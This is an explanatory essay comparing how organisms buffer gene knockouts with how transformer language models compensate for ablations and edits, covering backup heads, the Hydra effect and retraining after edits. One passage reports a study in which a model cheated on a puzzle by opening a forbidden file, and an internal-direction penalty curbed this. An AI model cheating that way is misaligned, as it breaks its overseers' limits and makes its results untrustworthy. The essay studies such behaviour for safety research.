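# Do trained networks compensate for targeted internal edits the way organisms buffer knockouts?

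## The question and the terms it needs

Genetic robustness, the ability of an organism to stay alive and healthy despite changes to its genes, is common. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017), a review of how organisms cope with lost genes, notes that only about a fifth of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory. Artificial neural networks show something that looks similar. When researchers switch off part of a trained language model, the behaviour they had traced to that part often continues.

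Most zebrafish that lack *egfl7*, a gene active in the lining of blood vessels, have no obvious defects. The language-model case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. When they disabled all the components they had found that copy the right name to the end of a sentence, the model's margin in favour of that name shrank by only 5%.

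The resemblance could be superficial, and it matters in practice whether it is. A developer might delete the internal feature behind a dangerous behaviour and then keep training the model for other purposes. If training tends to restore the behaviour while the deletion is still in place, the edit works only temporarily. Biologists have done decades of experiments on what happens after a targeted loss, but the results are a guide to networks only where the causes of compensation are the same.

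### Genes, knockouts and knockdowns

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into messenger RNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's glossary entry *Messenger RNA (mRNA)* explains that this RNA carries the gene's information out of the nucleus to the machinery that makes proteins. That machinery reads the RNA's bases in threes, and each triplet specifies the next amino acid in the chain that forms the protein. Proteins do most of the cell's work. A gene's expression is how much of its product the cell makes. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits.

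A knockout permanently changes the DNA so that the gene no longer functions. A knockdown lowers the amount of working RNA or protein, often with a short synthetic molecule that binds the messenger RNA, and its effect usually wears off. The two methods often affect organisms differently, though their effects should be similar if only the missing protein mattered. El-Brolosy and Stainier list ten genes, in organisms from a small flowering plant to humans, for which the knockdown did more visible harm than the knockout. Either the knockdown reagents cause additional damage, or knockout organisms have some way of coping with the loss that knockdown organisms lack.

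### How a transformer computes and learns

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers, a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the architecture in the way most researchers now use. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back:

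new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

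Because each component adds its output to the stream, the stream at any point is the original token vector plus all earlier outputs. A later head's output can therefore depend on what an earlier head added, and on whether that addition is missing. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A concept often corresponds to a direction in that space. The further an activation (the vector the model has computed at that point) lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

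A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and training sets them. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, about 0.7 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Training computes the gradient by carrying the error backwards through the layers, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, generally on a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

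*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this procedure that a feature exists in a network because it lowered the loss, and that two features that lower the loss equally well are equally good for training. This matters for edits because training does not favor the original component over an equally effective substitute.

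Researchers probe such networks by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and watching what changes. Wang and colleagues found that replacing it with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of baseline, so they substituted that average, taken over sentences with unrelated names. Another option is the component's output on a different input. Wang and colleagues call these ablations "knockouts", but an ablation usually lasts for one forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged, so in that respect it is closer to a knockdown.

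An edit, by contrast, is a lasting change to the weights or the internal computation. One kind is projection, which deletes the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. For a single direction *v* of length one, it turns an activation *z* into *z* − (*v*·*z*)*v*. If *z* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which keeps the second coordinate but loses whatever the first one carried. Fel and colleagues study a projection that stays fixed at one point in the network while all the weights around it keep training.

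### Three time scales

The mechanism that preserves a function after damage may exist beforehand, start in response to the damage, or develop afterwards through a long search. El-Brolosy and Stainier give genetic examples of each: a second gene with an overlapping job, a regulatory network that changes the expression of other genes, and new mutations that accumulate in yeast and partly or fully rescue it.

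The philosopher Trey Boone discusses two experiments in which mouse neurons compensated in different ways but kept the same firing pattern (Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*). Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, fire in bursts that depend on sodium flowing into the cell. Swensen and Bean reduced the sodium current with a fast-acting drug. This changed the shape of the electrical spike, which in turn reduced the outward potassium current by roughly half, so the bursts continued. The cell had no time to make new channels, but its existing channels responded to the changed voltage and could compensate for a loss of up to about 50% of the sodium conductance. Swensen and Bean also examined mice without the gene for one type of sodium channel. Their Purkinje cells also burst normally, but these cells had increased their calcium conductance and made their potassium channels less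 responsive to calcium.

Neither case involves re-optimisation, which occurs in a population rather than a single animal, as many variants arise over generations and selection keeps the ones that work.

The time scales are easier to separate in a network, because the weights stay fixed during a forward pass. A later head can contribute more after an earlier one is removed, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed the same effect with whole attention layers in *The Hydra Effect*. This is in a sense a response to injury, but the later layer is applying the same rule to a different input, and that rule was in the weights before the edit. Self-repair within a single pass therefore resembles the drugged Purkinje cell much more than the mutant one.

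Training happens on a different timescale, over thousands of weight updates, and its nearest biological counterpart is evolution. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied both timescales in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They followed 34 transformers through training and saw heads that continue repeated patterns form at a distinct point early on. Separately, they removed such heads from small models at test time, and the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text, as many ablations do damage. The first observation concerns how weights change, and the second concerns what fixed weights do. So if a model still performs well in a single pass after an ablation, that is no evidence of whether it would regrow the component under fine-tuning.

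In the mutant neuron, the damage itself changes the mix of ion channels, without any search over alternatives. An ordinary forward pass has no corresponding step.

### Compensation, reversal and drift

Take a behaviour that depends on the sum of two components, output = *a* + *b*, and say that the behaviour appears whenever the output is above 5. An experimenter sets *a* to zero. The behaviour can still be there at a later check for any of these reasons:

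| What happens | Before | Just after removing *a* | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 4 + 6 = 10 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Change in *b* | 8 + 2 = 10 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Return of *a* | 8 + 2 = 10 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 8 + 2 = 10 |

With redundancy, the behaviour never disappears, because *b* was enough by itself. In the middle row, it disappears, then returns as *b* grows. Both are compensation, meaning that activity or change elsewhere maintains or restores the behaviour while the damage remains. The last row is reversal, in which the edit is undone and the original component works as before. To prevent reversal, a developer needs to better protect the edited part from change, but this does nothing against compensation.

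A component may also be able to compensate but not do so. Zebrafish have two closely related muscle genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. The review *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* reports that fish without a working *smyd1b* develop muscle disease. Experimenters rescued these fish by supplying extra *smyd1a*, but the fish had not raised its expression on their own. The review classes this as functional redundancy. In terms of the sum, *b* could have compensated but stayed at 2.

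Drift is a separate matter. Suppose the edit leaves the output at 0 + 2, and the model then trains on some unrelated task that happens to use *b*. In one run *b* ends at 6 and the behaviour is back, while in another it ends at −1. Nothing pulled it towards 10. Drift is the loss of an edit's effect through other weight changes without any pull towards the original behaviour, and a single run in which *b* reaches 6 looks exactly like compensation. (Fel and colleagues also use the word for something else, a concept's direction moving away from the detector meant to read it.)

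The two differ in training demand, which is how much the current training loss would fall if the removed behaviour came back. Let the loss be half the squared distance between the output and 10. The loss is 0 before the edit and ½ × 8² = 32 with *a* held at zero, so the demand is 32. The gradient with respect to *b* is then −8, and with a step size of 0.1 the first update takes *b* from 2 to 2.8 and the second takes it to 3.52. Each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After five updates, *b* is about 5.3 and the behaviour has returned. The gradient with respect to *a* stays at zero because the edit multiplies *a* by zero, so changing *a* cannot affect the output. If the loss had not depended on the output, the demand would have been zero and *b* would have stayed at 2.

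If the experimenter instead sets *a* to zero once and leaves it free to train, *a* and *b* receive the same gradient and rise together until their sum is 10, with *a* at 4 and *b* at 6. Half of the recovery is then reversal and half is compensation. Whether training undoes an edit therefore depends on whether the edit is held in place throughout training or only sets a new starting value.

### What an experiment has to measure

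The behaviour needs to be measured with the edit still in place, both immediately and later, and on a finer scale than pass or fail. Only the early measurement can distinguish redundancy from regrowth. The finer scale matters because a function can look intact when it has weakened. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models partly compensate for the ablation of many single attention heads in later layers, but that a small, noticeable loss in the logits remains. Some apparent robustness is also due to incomplete testing, as geneticists have found. Boone describes mice without a certain hormone receptor that had seemed normal on a long list of tests. Then researchers made them swim for an unrelated experiment and noticed that they stayed wet. Their coats held nearly twice as much water, which left them badly unable to regulate their temperature. The German Mouse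 Clinic, which examines mutants by a standard protocol, found previously unknown abnormalities in 95% of the first 80 or so lines it analysed.

The state of the edited part must be measured separately, because behaviour alone cannot distinguish the last two rows of the table. This means checking that the gene is still broken in an organism, or, in a network, confirming that the projection still operates or comparing the edited weights before and after training. Measuring *b* also helps. If *a* contributed 8 directly and removing it lowers the output by only 1, *b* must have risen by 7. McGrath and colleagues use the same arithmetic when they compare a layer's direct contribution to the answer with the total change after they ablate the layer and let everything downstream react.

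The final term is a control with equally severe but untargeted damage. A network that improves after an edit and some fine-tuning may only be recovering as it would from any disturbance of that size. In biology, the concern is with the damage rather than the recovery, because a reagent can harm an animal for reasons unrelated to its target. According to the review *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, such off-target and toxic effects often explain why zebrafish knockdowns look worse than mutants. As a check, El-Brolosy and Stainier recommend giving the knockdown reagent to animals or cells that already lack the gene, since any harm it does there cannot come from losing the gene's product.

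For networks, the usual control is a random direction. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) used one to study unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as though it had never seen certain training data. Replacing mismatched features with those of a model retrained without the data made later relearning look more like the retrained model's, but replacing them with random directions did not. Fel and colleagues used a similar control for a training penalty, in a model trained on a number puzzle that it could cheat at by opening a forbidden file. Penalising an internal direction linked to cheating nearly eliminated the cheating. When they penalised a random direction instead, cheating rose from about 15% of attempts to all of them within ten updates, just as it did with no penalty.

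Both controls show that the choice of direction matters, but neither quite matches the severity of the targeted edit. Matching it is hard because, in a stream of a thousand dimensions, a random direction carries on average a thousandth of an activation's squared length. Deleting one therefore has almost no effect, while deleting a direction the model relies on can substantially hurt performance. A fair comparison would remove enough random directions to raise the loss as much as the targeted edit does, then train both models in the same way.

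## Buffering that is in place before a gene is lost

Members of a wild species usually look more alike than their genetic differences would suggest. In 1942 the British biologist Conrad Waddington proposed an explanation he called canalization. *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm* quotes his description of developmental reactions as adjusted to produce "one definite end-result" even if conditions differ slightly along the way. For example, the veins in a fly's wing form the same pattern even though the temperature varies and every fly carries a slightly different set of genes.

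Waddington had small disturbances in mind when he described canalization, and losing a gene is a large one, so canalization does not imply that knockouts will be harmless. *Waddington's canalization revisited* (Siegal and Bergman, 2002) recounts his observation that most mutant strains vary in appearance much more than the wild form does. *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness* describes one explanation, which is that major mutations disrupt the buffering itself. A knockout strain might then look normal on average while its members differ more from one another, and an experiment that compared only averages would miss this.

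### Variation that normally stays hidden

Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, exposed such hidden differences in a wild strain of fruit flies from Edinburgh. At normal temperatures, all the flies had a complete set of wing veins. When he heated the pupae to 40 °C for four hours, about a third of the first batch (747 of 2,213) grew wings with a small crossvein broken or missing. He then bred only from the affected flies and heated each new generation the same way, and by the twentieth generation almost 98% responded to the heat.

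In generation 14, a few unheated flies also had the defect. Waddington bred from flies like these and obtained lines in which 67% to 95% of flies had it without heat shock. Selection had worked from the start, so he concluded that the relevant genetic differences were already present in the original strain. New mutations could hardly explain the result, since many genes were involved and each mutation would have had to arise in many flies at once.

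He suggested that the genes' effects add up, but that in the original flies the total never reached the threshold for losing the vein. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the original flies' totals range from 3 to 7, so they all look the same. If heat adds 4, the flies at 6 and 7 lose the vein, and breeding from them raises the totals until some flies reach 10 without heat. Nothing in this account detects or corrects a disturbance, and the flies at 3 and 7 look alike only because both are below the threshold.

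### Hsp90 and the filter of selection

Some proteins may suppress variation more directly. Hsp90 is a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shapes. In *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (2024), Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues review several decades of work on Hsp90, beginning with experiments that Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist published in 1998. Rutherford and Lindquist impaired Hsp90 in fruit flies with a mutation or a drug, and abnormalities appeared in nearly every part of the adult body. The kind of abnormality depended on the strain, with deformed eyes in one and deformed wings in another. When they bred from affected flies, the traits soon appeared even in descendants whose Hsp90 worked.

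Rutherford and Lindquist concluded that Hsp90 normally hides genetic differences, which can then accumulate until stress exposes them. Other researchers found similar effects in plants, yeast and fish. Inhibiting Hsp90 in embryos of the Mexican cavefish, for example, produced fish with unusually large or small eyes, and the small-eyed fish had small-eyed offspring.

Tawfeeq and colleagues describe a worm experiment that is closer to a knockout. Only some worms that lack the gene *tbx-9* develop abnormally, and the amount of the chaperone Hsp90 in each worm varies by chance. About 70% of the embryos with little Hsp90 were abnormal, while high levels greatly reduced the harm. Hsp90 cannot fold a protein that the cell no longer makes, so it presumably helped by supporting other proteins in the same process.

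These results do not establish that Hsp90 protects organisms from mutations in general, because wild populations contain only the mutations that selection has not removed. Suppose Hsp90 hides the effects of 20 out of every 100 new mutations, and selection removes 70 of the 80 whose effects are visible. Hsp90 then hides 20 of the 30 that remain. A researcher who sampled the population would find that Hsp90 hides two thirds of its variation, although it hides only a fifth of new mutations.

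Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, tested this possibility in 94 yeast lines with a common ancestor. Earlier researchers had repeatedly restarted each line from one randomly chosen colony, so that harmful mutations could persist by luck. The team inhibited Hsp90, photographed the cells and condensed 132 measurements of their shape into 29 traits. If Hsp90 buffered the new mutations, the lines should have become more different. They became significantly more alike in 7 traits and more different in none.

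The same drug tended to increase the differences within four collections of natural and brewing strains, as expected from the older studies. It tended to reduce the differences among 78 offspring of a cross between two distant strains. These offspring had combinations of genes that selection had never acted on. In all the collections, the drug mostly changed which strains had larger or smaller values and had little effect on the overall spread.

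That is strong evidence against Hsp90 as a general buffer of new mutations in yeast, at least for cell shape. Other chaperones may behave differently. Tawfeeq and colleagues report that bacterial enzymes tolerated more new mutations when cells made extra of the chaperone system GroEL/ES. *Gim3 buffers and potentiates de novo mutations that affect fluconazole susceptibility* (2026) describes a yeast gene that weakens the effects of some new mutations and strengthens those of others.

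### Spare copies and different parts that overlap

When a protein is missing, something else has to do its work. The simplest arrangement is redundancy, a second copy of the same part, as in a boat with two engines. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* contrasts this with a boat that has sails and oars. Biologists call the second arrangement degeneracy, in which structurally different parts can perform the same function. In 2001 Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued that degeneracy is found throughout biology, and *Degeneracy* draws on their review to distinguish it from redundancy.

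Degenerate parts usually overlap only partly in function. A boat's crew can row when there is no wind for the sails, but they can't row for days. Two identical engines can replace each other in any weather, but the same contaminated fuel will stop both. Degeneracy thus protects against a wider range of accidents than a spare copy does, although the substitute may work only under some conditions.

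*Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives an example from Eve Marder's work on a small neural circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. One neuron and two others electrically coupled to it set the pace, and the remaining neurons follow. Two computer models of the circuit had very different ion channels and connections between neurons but fired in the same pattern. Recordings from real animals also showed the same rhythm despite differences in the underlying parts. Boone cites similar findings that the density of a channel can vary severalfold between single neurons that respond almost identically.

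Two circuits with the same rhythm may differ in which losses they can tolerate. Suppose the rhythm requires a total current of at least 5, and two channel types supply 8 and 2 in one animal and 2 and 8 in another, for a total of 10 in each. Deleting the first channel type leaves 2 in the first animal, which loses the rhythm, and 8 in the second, which keeps it. The variety Marder found shows that many settings work, but each animal has only one of them when the damage occurs.

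Suitable parts may also need time to take over. In Boone's example, a spider that sheds a leg walks badly at first because its nervous system still moves the remaining legs in a pattern meant for eight. It recovers as that pattern adjusts. The spider was therefore not buffered against losing the leg, although the other seven were capable of walking all along.

### How many genes an organism can lose

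Organisms often survive the loss of a gene, but complete buffering is much less common. Yeast can survive in the laboratory without any one of about four fifths of its protein-coding genes. In mice, according to Boone, roughly 15% of knockouts kill the animal during development. Estimates of the share with little or no visible effect range from 10–15% to about 30%. These figures imply that about 55–75% of knockouts leave a living mouse with a detectable defect.

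Duplicate genes account for some of the harmless deletions, but researchers have disagreed about how many. Siegal and Bergman cite a study from 2000 in which Andreas Wagner analysed gene sequences and expression across the yeast genome. He attributed yeast's tolerance of deletions to interactions between unrelated genes rather than to duplicates. In 2003, Zhenglong Gu and colleagues compared yeast genes with and without duplicates, and found that deleting a gene was less likely to do serious harm if it had a duplicate, especially a closely similar one. They estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the deletions that have no visible effect.

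Deleting genes in pairs can reveal buffering that single deletions miss. If one deletion reduces growth to 90% of the normal rate and another to 80%, and the two act independently, the double mutant should grow at about 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the normal rate. If it grows at only 40%, the genes interact. If it dies although each single mutant lives, geneticists call the pair synthetic lethal.

In 2016 Michael Costanzo and colleagues reported making more than 23 million yeast double mutants. About 550,000 of them, a little over 2%, grew worse than expected from the single mutants, with effects ranging from slightly slower growth to death. Another 350,000 or so grew better than expected. Essential genes, which the team had to weaken instead of deleting, had the most such interactions. These results indicate that the cell depends on many otherwise dispensable genes once a particular partner gene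 is gone. They also indicate that most pairs of genes do not compensate for each other's loss. However, finding that a pair is synthetic lethal (the cell can survive losing either gene but not both) does not show whether the surviving gene was already active enough to compensate or the cell increased its expression after the first loss.

Many deletions that seem harmless are harmless only in the conditions tested. Boone quotes the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who shared a Nobel prize for the knockout method: "If we knock out a gene and don't see something, we're not looking correctly." In 2008 Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the yeast deletion strains in more than a thousand tests with different chemicals and stresses. For 97% of the genes, they found at least one condition in which the deletion measurably affected growth. Some mutant mice also seemed healthy until they had to swim.

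Evolutionary theory gives some support to Capecchi's scepticism. If a gene had a perfect backup in every condition, selection could not preserve both, because a mutation could disable either one without harming the organism. Genes that persist for millions of years probably do something that nothing else does equally well, even if the benefit is small. A yeast strain that produces 1% fewer cells per generation than its competitors would look normal on a laboratory plate. After 500 generations, the ratio of its cells to theirs would be 0.99^500 of its starting value, or less than 1%.

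Published examples probably exaggerate how often organisms cope. A knockout that kills an animal as expected raises few questions, but a mutant that stays healthy without an important gene needs explaining and often leads to a paper. For example, El-Brolosy and Stainier chose the ten genes they list because the mutants did better than the knockdowns, so the list cannot show how often mutants and knockdowns agree. Systematic collections that cover nearly every gene avoid this bias and are a better basis for general claims. They support the claim that cells and animals often survive the loss of one gene, but not the stronger claim that organisms normally hide the effects of that loss.

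### Did robustness evolve for its own sake?

Waddington thought that natural selection produces canalization. If one form of a wing is best, selection should favour anything that keeps development close to it. But Tawfeeq and colleagues point out that harmful mutations are rare in most organisms, so protection against them helps only occasionally. Strong selection for the best form also removes the genetic variation that would make such protection useful. Siegal and Bergman cite a mathematical model in which, for this reason, buffering against mutations increased with the strength of selection only up to a point.

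Siegal and Bergman asked whether robustness could evolve without any preferred form. They simulated populations of 500 individuals, each with a network of ten genes that switch one another on and off. At each step, the expression *s* of gene *i* was set by the rule

*s*ᵢ(next) = *f*(*w*ᵢ₁*s*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ᵢ₁₀*s*₁₀)

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the effect of gene *j* on gene *i*, and *f* is a steep curve that turns almost any positive sum into +1 (on) and almost any negative sum into −1 (off). Development consisted of repeating this step until the pattern of expression settled. Networks that had not settled after 100 steps left no offspring. Mutations replaced individual weights with random numbers, and evolution ran for 400 generations.

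In some runs, individuals did better the closer their final pattern was to a target, while in others any stable pattern was equally good. The networks became less sensitive to mutation at about the same rate in both cases. Parents with robust networks might have had an advantage because more of their offspring reached a stable pattern. Siegal and Bergman removed that advantage by letting every pair try again until it produced a stable offspring, and robustness still evolved. It increased most in densely connected networks. When about three quarters of the possible connections existed, the share of mutations that left development stable rose from 73% to 95%.

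The steep curve suggests how a network can tolerate damage without any backup component. For example, one gene might have inputs of +0.9, +0.8 and −0.3, which add up to 1.4, while another has inputs of +0.9, −0.8 and +0.1, which add up to 0.2. Both sums are positive, so both genes are on and behave identically before any damage. If each gene loses its +0.9 input, the first sum drops to 0.5 and that gene stays on, but the second drops to −0.7 and that gene switches off.

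Selection in these simulations eliminated unstable networks but did not reward a particular form or robustness as such. Siegal and Bergman acknowledge that it is hard to imagine a natural case in which stability matters and form does not. Their mutations also changed one connection at a time, whereas a knockout removes all of a gene's effects at once. *Channelling Evolution* (Niven, 2004) describes their follow-up, which deleted whole genes from similar networks. Populations descended from the knockouts varied much more than populations with intact networks, and yeast knockouts likewise varied more in gene expression than normal yeast. Networks can therefore be robust to small changes and still lose some of that robustness when a gene is deleted. The follow-up also weakens the case for treating Hsp90 as special, because removing almost any well-connected gene might expose hidden variation.

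Real gene networks seem to have a structure that favours stability. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, 2025) reviews models that treat each gene as either on or off. In a canalizing rule, one input can determine the result by itself. Under the rule "on if A is on, or if B and C are both on", for example, losing B or C makes no difference while A is on. Canalizing rules become very rare among random rules as the number of inputs grows, but they make up almost all the rules in models that experts have built from experimental data. This may be partly because "and" and "or" are easier to infer from a few experiments than more complicated rules. Even if the pattern is real, it does not settle the dispute, because selection may have favoured these rules for the stability they bring.

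Better evidence for direct selection comes from a virus that infects bacteria. Tawfeeq and colleagues describe an experiment in which some populations of the virus usually infected cells alone, while others usually shared them. In a shared cell, a defective virus can use working proteins made by its neighbours. The populations that usually shared cells ended up less robust to mutation than the others. Robustness can evidently depend on how much a defect harms the virus carrying it, at least in an RNA virus, where mutations are frequent. In organisms that mutate less often, robustness to mutation may instead be a side effect of protection against heat and other everyday stresses, which chaperones also provide. Evidence linking the two kinds of robustness is mixed, and experiments on the bacterium *E. coli* found that strains more robust to mutation were less robust to environmental change.

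The by-product explanation is the most likely to apply to trained neural networks. Ordinary training lowers the loss of the intact model and never runs it with a chosen component missing, though dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a partial exception. Training could still produce wide margins or overlapping parts, because they are among the ways to reach a low loss. Either would let a behaviour survive an ablation, but neither would tend to restore a behaviour that an edit had removed.

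## How an unchanged network absorbs an ablation in one forward pass

The most detailed studies of how a network absorbs the loss of a component use GPT-2 small and unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. A typical sentence has Mary and John visiting a shop and breaks off just after John hands a drink to someone. The model should continue with Mary, the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect-object identification. They measure performance by the margin, which is the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. A margin of 2.57 means that the model gives Mary about 13 times John's probability.

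Wang and colleagues traced the answer to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of the earlier heads detect that John occurs twice and steer later heads away from that name. Three name-mover heads then attend from the end of the sentence to Mary (they read mainly from that word's stream) and copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues also identified eight backup heads, which contribute much more once the name movers are removed, and two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name the model is about to predict.

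### Where the lost contribution goes

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, set the outputs of the three name movers to zero. The average margin fell by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, which still favours Mary by about ten to one. Wang and colleagues had found a 5% drop when they substituted average outputs instead of zeros.

Removing the eight backup heads alone reduced the margin by 0.30. Removing both groups reduced it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the two separate reductions (0.58) and 1.9 times the total from removing the eleven heads one at a time (0.67). The pattern resembles synthetic lethality between genes, although removing both groups is not lethal here, since a margin of 1.27 remains.

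Gong and colleagues also calculated how many logits each head adds directly to the margin, and summed these contributions by group:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The heads' contributions do not add up exactly to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute.) The backup heads offset less than half of the loss. The remaining heads offset slightly more, because on balance they had been pushing the prediction away from Mary and stopped doing so. This group includes the negative name movers, which probably account for much of the change because they had less of a prediction to suppress.

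Downstream components could cancel the backup heads' larger contributions. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' response to the damage does preserve some of the behaviour.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2023 in a larger model with cruder damage. They gave a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. They compared how strongly every layer pushed towards the model's original answer before and after the replacement. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 push harder, while the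 other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also compensated by lowering it less when an earlier layer no longer supported that answer. For ablations at middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was roughly proportional to the loss. At layer 23 of 32, where the fit was best, a linear fit between the layer's direct contribution and the later layers' response explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the response at that depth came from the MLPs.

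Dropout is not necessary for backup behaviour, since this Chinchilla model shows the effect and DeepMind trained it without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout as the cause because disabling random units throughout training could lead a model to spread its work across more of them. Dropout may still contribute to the effect in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues sketched two simple rules that would make a network insensitive to an ablation. Suppose an early component adds *x* to the output. Under erasure, a later component subtracts whatever the early one adds, so the total is zero whether or not the early component is working. Under self-repair in their narrower sense, the later component adds nothing while the early one works and supplies the missing *x* when it does not. Erasure needs only a fixed negative coefficient, but self-repair needs something like a switch. In 2026, the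 main question became which rule better describes real networks.

### Rescaling and erasure neurons

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary training text instead of selected prompts. They measured self-repair as the gap between a head's direct contribution to the correct next token's logit and the drop in that logit when the head was ablated. They found partial repair in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, and the model did better without the head.

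Some of this repair does not involve any other head or neuron. Before the final step that produces the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, an operation called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If *S* is the size before the ablation and *S′* the size after it,

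change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit − (*S*/*S′*) × head's contribution

when the replacement output contributes nothing of its own. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the stream shrinks so that *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The change is then 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. A 2% rescaling has made up 0.19 of the 0.5 logits lost. Rushing and Nanda saw this effect in isolation in a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model whose design leaves nothing after that head except the normalisation. Across many layers and models, rescaling offset roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution. They describe that figure as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap the extreme values that individual tokens produced.

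Rushing and Nanda also traced the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had seen in MLP layers to individual neurons. If an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later erasure neuron responds by adding −0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's −0.7 response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few such neurons can compensate for much of the loss. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final layer, replaced at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases where that head mattered most. But the neurons involved differed between prompts, and about 40% of the neurons in a layer also made small changes that largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably had no single mechanism, and they gave no overall figure for erasure neurons to compare with the 30% for rescaling.

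Rescaling accounts for at most a small part of the compensation in the two best-studied tasks. When Gong and colleagues fixed the LayerNorm scale at its values from the intact network, the backup heads in GPT-2 small still gained about 80% as much importance.

### Dormant backups or a standing coefficient

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant components that an ablation recruits. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures how much the model's output changes when one head is removed, first with the name movers present and then with them gone, and scores the head by the difference. A backup head scores high, while a head whose effect is the same in both conditions scores zero, whether it is important or irrelevant.

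The method ranked the eight known backups well above most other heads, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67. When the team removed other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage, the score for finding the same backups dropped to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to any disturbance of that size. Evidence from other behaviours is weaker. The method's scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

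Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components which seem to react to an ablation are following a fixed rule that also operates in the intact model. They therefore reject the idea of recruitment. A single ablation cannot test this, because it gives only two points, before and after, which many rules could fit. So they varied the damage continuously.

Their main task asked four models to judge factual statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted, which made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly over half of the total effect on the verdict. They set the core's activation to

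midpoint + λ × half the gap

where the midpoint lies halfway between its values on the two statements, and the gap is its normal value on the statement being judged minus its value on the partner. λ is the dose. If a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the midpoint is 4 and half the gap is 2. A dose of λ = 1 leaves the true statement at 6, λ = 0 gives 4, which carries no information about the verdict, and λ = −1 gives 2, the value for the opposite verdict.

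At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution *E* of a component further along. They replaced its activation with the value it would take on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin for the correct verdict fell. A positive *E* means that the component supports the correct verdict, and a negative one means that it works against it. Their proposed law is

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

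The term "own" is the contribution that remains when the core carries no information, and γ is the change in contribution per unit of the core's signal. Components with a positive γ are relays, which pass the core's signal on, and those with a negative γ are counterweights, whose contribution rises as the signal weakens.

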